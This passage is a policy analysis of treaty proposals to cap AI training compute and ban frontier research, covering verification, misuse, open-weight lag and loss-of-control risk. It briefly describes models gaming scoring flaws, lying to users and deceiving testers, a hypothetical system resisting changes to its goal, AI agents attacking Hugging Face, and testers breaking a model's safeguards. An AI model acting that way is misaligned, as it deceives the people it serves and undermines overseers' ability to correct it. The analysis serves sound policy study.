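Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the people involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so interviews would cover only the most likely violators.

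Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best sources of information about secret projects. A treaty could reward whistleblowers financially and offer their families asylum. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2 billion to people who reported financial crimes. For declared organisations, Scher favours software that checks research code for banned work and shows inspectors only the violations. The software would have to resist attempts to fool it, and inspectors would need proof that it had examined all the code.

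A secret research team would need to test its ideas at scale, so it would want access to a large cluster. Inspectors would already be monitoring the known large clusters under the treaty, and could also review the training code there for methods that were not in use before the ban. Limits on compute would thus help enforce limits on research. Inspectors could not apply this check to a hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem of all.

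A ban could still be worthwhile if it deterred most researchers. Scher expects that the threat of prison and the loss of investment would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress starts at threefold gains a year and slows in proportion to effort, a tenfold drop in effort would lengthen the time for a cap to weaken a hundredfold from about 4 years to 42. The benefit would probably be smaller, because surviving projects might be well-funded government programmes and a smaller research community might waste less effort on duplicate work.

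Government programmes are also the hardest to rule out. Barnett points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. Its rivals would then go on suspecting a secret programme, even if none existed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

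Enforcement would become harder if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but not rare experts. Inspectors would have to check what people were using existing models for. Because running a model takes few chips, Scher thinks this would work only if inspectors monitored almost every relevant cluster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a tamper-resistant system for checking the inputs and outputs of models would take one to four years to develop.

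Scher is unsure how easily governments could verify a research ban. His analysis suggests that verification is more likely to work on law-abiding companies than on a government determined to evade the ban.

### The case against tighter control

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued against relying on compute thresholds. He wrote that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, but a higher one misses increasingly capable models. Lowering the threshold, as a treaty would, catches more of those models but burdens small developers more. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs only about $70,000.

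Ball thought governments should assume they do not control AI and should prepare society to live with it. He warned that trying to control it could create a situation like the "War on Drugs", in which enforcement pushes development out of sight and leaves governments with less control than before. He was writing about domestic rules and did not discuss a research ban, but his warning applies even more strongly to one, because a ban would give researchers more reason to hide their work.

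The drug comparison fits a high cap poorly. Many people can produce drugs cheaply, whereas only a few organisations can train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and they need expensive chips from a handful of suppliers. The comparison fits better as the cap falls. At 10^23 FLOP, thousands of organisations could afford to break the cap, and the police would be looking for a few chips instead of a large data centre.

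A research ban could also do harm if it worked. Scher warns that governments could use the monitoring that enforces it to suppress political opponents or legitimate research, and that inspectors could leak secrets. Software that reports everything on a researcher's computer would be easier to abuse than a whistleblower hotline. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

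American courts might not allow a broad ban on publishing AI research. US law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default since 1946, even when private citizens produce it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. AI research would be harder to restrict than weapons design, because many more people work on it and much of it is already public.

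## Does a training compute limit reduce misuse?

A perfectly enforced cap on training compute would prevent criminals, terrorists and hostile states from using models stronger than the cap allows, because nobody would have built them. But most people who misuse models don't train them. They buy, download or steal them, and a cap on training does nothing about models that already exist when it takes effect.

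### What a cap and a trigger could prevent

A dangerous model can reach the wrong people if its developer publishes the weights, a spy steals them, or a customer using the model on the company's servers gets around its refusals. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, stress that publishing the weights is irreversible. A cap on training compute blocks all of these routes and also prevents kinds of misuse that nobody thought to test for.

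Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four possible futures for AI policy. They rate the risk of misuse as low if countries jointly halt frontier development and high if governments keep regulating lightly. But they also rate it as low in two futures without an agreed cap, one where the US government races to build the most advanced AI itself and one where countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Both futures depend on keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and both are MIRI researchers who favour a halt mainly because they fear a loss of control.

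When a compute threshold serves as a trigger, a developer who crosses it has to test whether the model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. If it could, the developer can keep the weights private and strengthen the safeguards, and the government can warn the people who would have to defend against an attack.

Pilz and colleagues explain that a trigger can work even though it covers few companies, because most dangerous abilities probably appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most on compute. GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, showed new abilities in mathematics and coding when it came out. A regulator who watches the few largest developers should therefore learn of most new dangers early, if the tests catch them.

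A tested model can also become more dangerous after its release. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, can raise a model's ability as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would. They mention that regulators can allow for this by setting the compute threshold well below the level at which models become dangerous, and lower still for open-weight models, which outsiders can train further and nobody can recall.

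### How a dangerous ability spreads

Pilz and colleagues describe how an ability that only one company has becomes common. They write the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into FLOP and depends on the price of chips, and f_a converts FLOP into performance and depends on algorithms. Both conversions improve over time, with two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the richest developers keep advancing.

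An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today costs about $70 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the price of computation halves every two years, then after four years the same ability would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $220,000. A small criminal organisation could then afford it, not just a large company.

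A cap in FLOP only partly limits misuse. Cheaper chips let more people afford to reach or break the cap, though they do not change what a developer can achieve with 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms increase what everyone can achieve under the cap.

A cap would also narrow the gap between rich and poor developers. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders lose their advantage when a task has a natural ceiling on performance. For example, classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them little since. A training cap would have a similar effect, because the richest company could use no more than 10^24 FLOP on a model, and a start-up could afford the same amount.

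Defenders may rely on having stronger models than attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the strongest models could find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. A cap on training compute would remove much of that lead, although defenders could still run more copies of their models than an attacker could. They could also keep using stronger models from before the treaty, if the treaty allowed it.

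### How far behind are open-weight models?

A training compute cap cannot remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The best of these released before a treaty takes effect would remain available to anyone with suitable hardware, so the cap could prevent only misuse that requires a more capable model.

Open-weight models are close behind the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. The 8-point gap is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

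Cyber skills matter more for misuse, and the lag there may be a little longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as of October 2026.

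CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. These wide gaps are compatible with a lag of a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured, so a model that matched the best models of February was well behind the best of June.

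Open models may also lag further behind than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's general index, the real lag is closer to eight months than four.

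Even with a lag of eight months, criminals could soon use models that recently led the field. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

An attacker also needs little hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card caught up with frontier models within a year. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on a user's own machine, so the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach modelled on nuclear verification is no longer enough for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI.

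Even a low training threshold would not stop people from adapting a downloaded model for crime, because fine-tuning takes so little compute. A treaty could instead forbid developers from publishing the weights of new models above some threshold, which would probably reduce misuse more than a cap on training. Governments have so far done little of this kind. For example, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

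Such a ban would also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated because hospitals cannot adapt as fast as criminals, who change their methods within a week.

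### Biological models that need little compute

Someone could use a model trained on DNA or protein sequences to design a drug or a more dangerous virus, and such models take much less compute to train than chatbots. Biden's executive order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them, which lapsed with the rest of the order in January 2025.

Developers of biological models have used very different amounts of compute:

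| Model | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (DeepMind) | Predicts the shapes of proteins | about 10^20 |
| ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale, 2024) | Designs proteins | about 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, 2025) | Models and generates DNA sequences | about 2.2 × 10^24 |

The AlphaFold figure comes from Pilz and colleagues, and EvolutionaryScale published the ESM3 figure. The Evo 2 figure is a rough calculation that multiplies its 40 billion parameters by its 9.3 trillion training tokens, at six operations per parameter per token.

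The two large models are well above 10^23, so the executive order's threshold would have covered them. They are also slightly above the 10^24 cap in the MIRI draft, which would forbid them unless an exception applied. But they are below the thresholds in European, Californian and New York law.

AlphaFold falls below all of these thresholds, and even below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 performs 10^20 FLOP in about three days. A threshold low enough to cover AlphaFold would apply to ordinary university research worldwide, and inspectors could not enforce it.

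Pistillo and colleagues describe further problems with a biological threshold. Regulators would struggle to check how much of a model's training data was biological. The word "primarily" also left a gap. A developer could train a model on every known protein sequence, add enough ordinary text that biology made up less than half of the data, and stay under the general threshold of 10^26.

Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and then published its weights. Leaving them out reduces what the model can do with such viruses, but someone who has the missing sequences could try to fine-tune the model on them.

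Biological models probably help trained scientists more than novices, because the user of a protein model still needs to know which sequence to ask for and how to turn it into a living organism. A chatbot can explain each step to a beginner. A low compute threshold for biological models therefore mainly addresses misuse by trained scientists, and does nothing about misuse by novices who have a good general model.

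### Toner's case against non-proliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued against trying indefinitely to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading. She agreed that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society is not ready, but she disagreed that strict controls on chips and model weights are the only answer.

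Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever the best models can do at a given time, which governments can track by watching the few largest computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The first model with that ability may be very expensive to build, but each year more people can build one. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, so a government that relies on controlling access must watch more and more people.

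Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could monitor a few enrichment plants at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls work better because nuclear weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also notes.

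Toner would rather use the time between when a leading company discovers an ability and when it becomes widespread, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. In that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and help hospitals and power companies improve their security.

She supports some limits on access, such as keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later, because the delay lengthens the buffer. She also thinks chip controls could work for frontier targets. Her argument does not cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

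The buffer may be too short for Toner's plan. In early 2025 she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open models lag by four to eight months, the buffer ended by about the end of that year. But those lags were measured on cyber tasks and general tests, and may not hold for biology. New vaccines and the factories to make them take years, while software companies can release a fix within weeks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warns that the shorter lag leaves cyber defenders less time to prepare.

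### How much time would a cap buy?

Supporters of a cap can reply that it would provide the time Toner's plan needs. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, only closed models have it, and a treaty imposes a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Training a new model with that ability under the cap would require a hundredfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about four years, several times longer than the present lag, and governments could use the time to screen DNA orders and replace old software. Scher estimates that efficiency improves about sixtyfold a year when developers are catching up with existing models. At that rate, the delay would be little more than a year.

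The reply works only for abilities that open-weight models lack. It also assumes that the closed models' weights stay secret, because theft could end the delay almost immediately. Developers who could distil the closed models would also catch up faster.

Unlike Toner's approach, the cap also reduces how much warning people get of new dangers. Without a cap, the richest company discovers a danger first and everyone else has some warning. With one, many developers could reach the same ability at about the same time, because they would all have the same amount of compute. Testers could recover some of the warning by studying strong models trained before the treaty, so destroying those models would remove an important source of information.

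Barnett and Scher doubt that extra time is enough, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues partly share this worry, since even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell likewise expect governments will increasingly need to restrict access to some abilities as AI improves.

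Toner concedes that attacks may cause huge damage if AI advances very quickly or defences prove too hard to build. But if defence against biological attack is nearly impossible, a cap that weakens every year would only postpone the attack. To prevent it, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and inspectors would end up searching for a few graphics cards, as in Toner's uranium example. The case for a cap against misuse is therefore strongest if defences are possible but take several years to build.

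### The threshold that misuse calls for

To reduce misuse, a compute threshold should mainly trigger duties for developers, with the strictest duties for those who want to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer refuse requests or withdraw the model, so before release it should have to test the model against people trying to remove its safeguards.

The trigger should be based on the least compute with which someone could build a dangerous model. If tests found a serious danger in models trained with 10^26 FLOP, allowing for a thirtyfold improvement after training would put the trigger at about 3 × 10^24. It would then have to fall as algorithms improved, reaching about 4 × 10^23 after two years if efficiency tripled annually. Each reduction would strengthen Sacks's objection. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 had by 2024,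 according to Pistillo and colleagues. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring only a short test at the lower levels, and nothing from a developer whose model stays on its own servers.

Biological models need a separate trigger. The old figure of 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable start because it covers the largest of these models, but the rule should depend on whether a model was trained on dangerous biological data, regardless of that data's share of the total. For models as small as AlphaFold, governments need controls that do not depend on compute. Most people who want to make a designed virus have to order DNA from a supplier, and the supplier can check the order whichever model generated the sequence.

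## Does a training compute limit prevent loss of control?

Preventing misuse mainly requires a trigger. Most treaty drafts that set a number for training compute aim instead to prevent loss of control, and nearly all of these use a cap. A cap works only if nobody can build an uncontrollable system without exceeding it, and nobody knows how much compute such a system would take.

### Why developers might lose control

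Scher and colleagues make the most detailed case for a cap in the MIRI draft. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build it, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

They fear this because engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and can neither read its goals from its billions of parameters nor set a goal by hand. Existing models sometimes cheat on tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, or lie to users, although their developers try to stop them. A far more capable system with a goal that nobody intended might prevent people from changing that goal, because the change would make the original goal harder to achieve.

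Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. These estimates are opinions about an event that has never happened. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller. Someone who expects safety research to keep up with AI's abilities has much less reason to accept their cap.

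### The drafts and their numbers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft with the same cap as MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in three more proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and three co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers could continue above a threshold if they passed audits.

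| Draft | Regulated training | Prohibited training |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No number listed | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
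| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a compute threshold | Projects that safety institutes pause |

The same compute limit can also mean different things depending on how operations are counted. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, his cap would exclude most of the computation in a modern training run, so negotiators would need a conversion rule like MIRI's.

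A cap of 10^27 FLOP does little to hold back current AI. David Sacks puts leading models at about that level, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than a tenth of it. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal would therefore rely mainly on the licences they require from 10^25 FLOP, and the effectiveness of those licences depends on how well the regulator judges what is safe.

Both proposals also cap processing speed, at 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 FLOP/s in Aguirre's. At full speed, a cluster at the first limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at the second would need less than four months. So *A Narrow Path* would give authorities much more time to find and stop a forbidden run, even though the two training caps are identical.

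Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint international laboratory, rather than competing companies, could develop models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could develop models trained with more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also study how to keep AI under control.

### Why MIRI chose 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to allow the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. It admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research unaided, so its team started from models that already existed.

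By mid-2025, several strong models had been trained with only a little more than 10^24 FLOP: an estimated 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The team thought that even the most advanced models of the time, which were trained with far more, could not yet cause the kind of catastrophe it feared. On that view, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave a margin below a level that seemed safe.

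The team had two reasons for not setting the cap at the frontier. First, AI companies had begun to say they could no longer rule out their models helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes of models speeding up AI research inside the companies. Testers might also have been underestimating what the models could do. Second, the team assumed that a treaty would take one or two years to come into force, and that by then better methods would produce more capable models with 10^24 FLOP.

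This reasoning depends on what the cap is for. Someone who mainly feared job losses might want a cap low enough that no new model outperformed existing ones, because even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, so in principle it could allow some progress beyond today's frontier. It prefers not to because it does not know how far beyond the frontier the danger begins.

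Arms control treaties have set limits below what states already had before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But the negotiators of 1922 knew roughly what a warship of a given size could do, while nobody knows even roughly what a model trained with a given number of FLOP can do.

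MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below the EU and Californian thresholds. One reader of MIRI's explanation suggested that lawmakers had chosen those thresholds for political feasibility, and the team agreed that its own contribution was the safety analysis. But the EU and Californian thresholds trigger legal obligations, so they can be higher than a ban meant to prevent an irreversible event. The comparison therefore does not show that 10^24 is too low. The number is a cautious judgement about 2025 models, and MIRI's analysis does not show that it is low enough to prevent loss of control.

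### A gamble on known methods

The institute itself calls its cap a gamble on the methods available when the treaty takes effect.

To see what is at stake, suppose that an uncontrollable system would take a certain amount of compute to train with today's methods, and that methods keep improving. The table shows how long it would take until 10^24 FLOP was enough:

| Compute needed with today's methods | If efficiency triples every year | If efficiency rises tenfold every year |
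|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 12.6 years | 6 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the true figure could lie outside the table. Miotti's 2023 draft deals with this by having states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. Miotti acknowledges that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. The states would still have to guess how far to lower the cap each year, because they could not measure how close anyone was to building dangerous AI.

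MIRI tries to stop algorithmic progress among lawful developers with a whitelist of approved techniques, which would cover a model's design, training procedure and data preparation. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in the code would have evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

The whitelist in effect creates two limits. A developer relying on methods from before the treaty can use up to 10^24 FLOP with approval, while one with a secret new method has to stay below 10^22 to avoid an inspection. MIRI is therefore also assuming that secret research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough to train a superintelligence. A secret method would have to be a hundred times as efficient as the whitelisted ones just to match an approved run at 10^24 FLOP. For comparison, the transformer made training about seven times as efficient.

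This margin shrinks if inspectors miss a cluster. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years, and its owner could use any method. MIRI thinks such a long run might be noticed, but that chance is a much weaker safeguard than an inspector reading the code.

The contents of the whitelist also matter, particularly for distillation, because the MIRI draft counts data generation as a technique. If the technical body approved this technique, developers under the cap could draw on the abilities of models trained with a hundred times more compute. Otherwise, the body would have to check the origin of enormous training sets, in which model-written text can be hard to recognise.

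### Models that already exist

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. Many more models above that level exist now.

Miotti's 2023 treaty would prohibit states and companies from developing, possessing, or using any model above the cap. Applied literally, it would shut down almost every leading AI service. It would also be unenforceable for models that people have downloaded.

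Scher and colleagues would let people keep their models but limit further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. This would rule out the largest kind of improvement. The smaller of the two reinforcement learning runs calculated earlier, at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, would be eight times the limit. But developers can also improve a model with much less compute, as DeepSeek did by distillation, and they would not need permission to do so.

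The limit on further training applies to each run, so negotiators would have to decide whether ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model counted as one. If they counted separately, a developer could, over time, apply almost any amount of extra training to a model that was already at the frontier.

Existing models would matter most if they could do AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that once a trained system could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would be far more intrusive. Governments would also need to control inference if a system could invent better training methods by itself, since slow connections between chips would not stop it from doing so.

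In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable of substantially advancing work on superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then, so a negotiator could not rely on that judgement today. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and MIRI expected its treaty to take effect between late 2026 and late 2027. Even on that schedule, the treaty might have taken effect only months before such a system existed.

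If inspectors cannot verify what chips are running, the MIRI draft's fallback is to switch them off. That could contain a dangerous model in a monitored data centre, but it would not affect copies of its weights elsewhere.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small-scale example of harm that a training compute limit can fail to prevent. OpenAI's agents did the damage while running. A low cap adopted years earlier would have prevented OpenAI from building the models behind them, but one adopted that month would have been too late to stop the attack.

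### Could audits replace the cap?

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would address some of these dangers, because auditors would examine a developer's security and management as well as its models. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. Developers could keep building larger models as long as they passed the audits.

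Preventing loss of control then depends on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing AI is immature. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that failing a dangerous-capability test is more informative than passing one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens probably cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that answers them well may or may not be able to. For loss of control, this means that tests can rule out danger from weak models with some confidence, but their results are ambiguous for the strong models that matter. If negotiators required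 developers to prove their models safe, as Miotti has proposed elsewhere, an honest developer of a very strong model might never be able to do so.

An audit regime and a cap therefore differ most when nobody knows whether a training run is too risky. Under the conditional treaty, auditors would have to decide that the risk was unacceptable before they could stop the run, whereas a cap would block any run above the limit without requiring that decision.

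### Is the limit too low, or far too high?

Critics have called MIRI's limits both too strict and too loose. One reader thought the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters was needlessly strict. He calculated that such a cluster, running at half speed, would need nearly 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, his figure for the largest training runs. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, he suggested a limit of 64 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about 50 years to match one of those runs, even if training methods became ten times as efficient.

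The MIRI team replied that it and the reader mostly disagreed about the target. The team wants to make training runs of 10^24 FLOP impractical, while the reader had aimed at 5 × 10^26. With the 8-bit arithmetic that the team considers realistic, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months. The reader's allowance for better methods is also small, because efficiency would improve tenfold in only about two years if it tripled annually. His limit would make sense only if the cap were much higher and algorithms improved little.

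Another commenter thought that training a superintelligence might take as little as 10^20 FLOP, about as much as AlphaFold took. A limit that low would be very impractical to enforce, so the commenter concluded that plans should not depend on enforcing one.

There is no direct evidence for a figure as low as 10^20 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues believe that much more efficient methods are possible. They note that people learn from far less data than today's models do. They rely on the research ban because a run of that size would need no approval and inspectors would never see it. No compute limit can help if the necessary method is already public. If nobody has discovered it, the outcome depends on whether the ban prevents its discovery, and the training cap helps little.

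### A jump after a halt

A halt could also make the eventual restart more dangerous. While the cap is in force, factories can keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods, openly or in secret. When the cap is lifted, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once, skipping the intermediate systems on which people might have noticed problems and learned to correct them.

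The size of the jump depends on what else the treaty restricts. Suppose a halt lasts ten years, the stock of chips grows tenfold, and the research ban slows efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year. The first large run afterwards could have nearly 600 times the effective compute of the last one before the halt. If training compute had previously grown about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the jump would equal about two and a half years of progress at that pace. Without the research ban, efficiency would keep tripling every year and the jump would equal about five years of progress.

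Defenders of a halt reply that it could be lifted in stages. An international body strong enough to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP could raise it to 3 × 10^24, test the resulting models and wait before raising it again. The MIRI draft would also keep the jump small by banning work on more efficient AI chips and allowing its council to limit how many chips the world produces each year.

This is a good answer if the halt ends as planned, but it does not help if the halt collapses, because nobody would then control the pace. Some critics of a long halt expect it to collapse, and one reports that such regimes often broke down in war games. Scher and colleagues concede that a state that abandoned the treaty could move quickly if the chips still existed. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against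 proposing this because people would lose the use of safe AI in the meantime.

Critics also say that a halt would slow the safety research needed before it could end. Researchers may learn more about controlling AI from more capable models, and might eventually use them to automate much of the work. If so, a pause of a few years spent using capable but still controllable models for safety research could achieve more than decades of research on weak ones.

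Scher and colleagues doubt this, because an AI capable enough to solve the problem may already be dangerous. Researchers would also need to trust the AI's results or be able to get useful work from a system they did not trust. The draft would allow runs above the cap for purposes such as safety evaluations, if the technical body approved and neither the United States nor China objected. How much research this allowed would depend on how willing all three were to permit such runs.

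### What should end the limit?

MIRI's team suggests conditions for lifting its proposed halt. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions. The other conditions are a scientific consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

The track record condition conflicts with Scher and colleagues' own argument. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, so success with weaker systems would be poor evidence about those systems. Miotti's 2023 draft has a different weakness. It would let an international agency lift the cap once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, so the agency would judge its own readiness.

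Finke (2026) gives the fullest treatment of the question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He reviewed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would become unnecessary. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave.

Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit by whether they track a real fall in risk (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave states (sovereignty), and whether similar rules have worked before (precedent).

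| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
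| Deciding on a condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are his own judgement. The problem is hard because the only condition he grades as highly accurate is also difficult to verify. A treaty could require mathematical proof that an AI is safe, but many developers consider this unattainable. It could instead require that researchers be able to explain every output of a model, but they have not agreed on what counts as an explanation.

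It could also require that testers fail to break a model's safeguards. In one study Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected system and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The study concerned misuse, and a system trying to deceive its testers would be even harder to assess.

Interested parties would try to influence whether any condition for lifting the limit was met. Companies would try to satisfy its wording, whether or not the risk had fallen. If lifting the limit required a period without AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident.

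Finke therefore recommends starting with a limit and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He imagines raising the limit in steps, which would also reduce the danger of a jump.

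This plan's weak point for preventing loss of control is that the agreement expires unless negotiators agree to extend it. A major power that wanted to resume development could wait for it to expire, even if nobody had learned how to control a superintelligence. The limit would also weaken in the meantime. If efficiency tripled every year, after five years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow developers to train a model that would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

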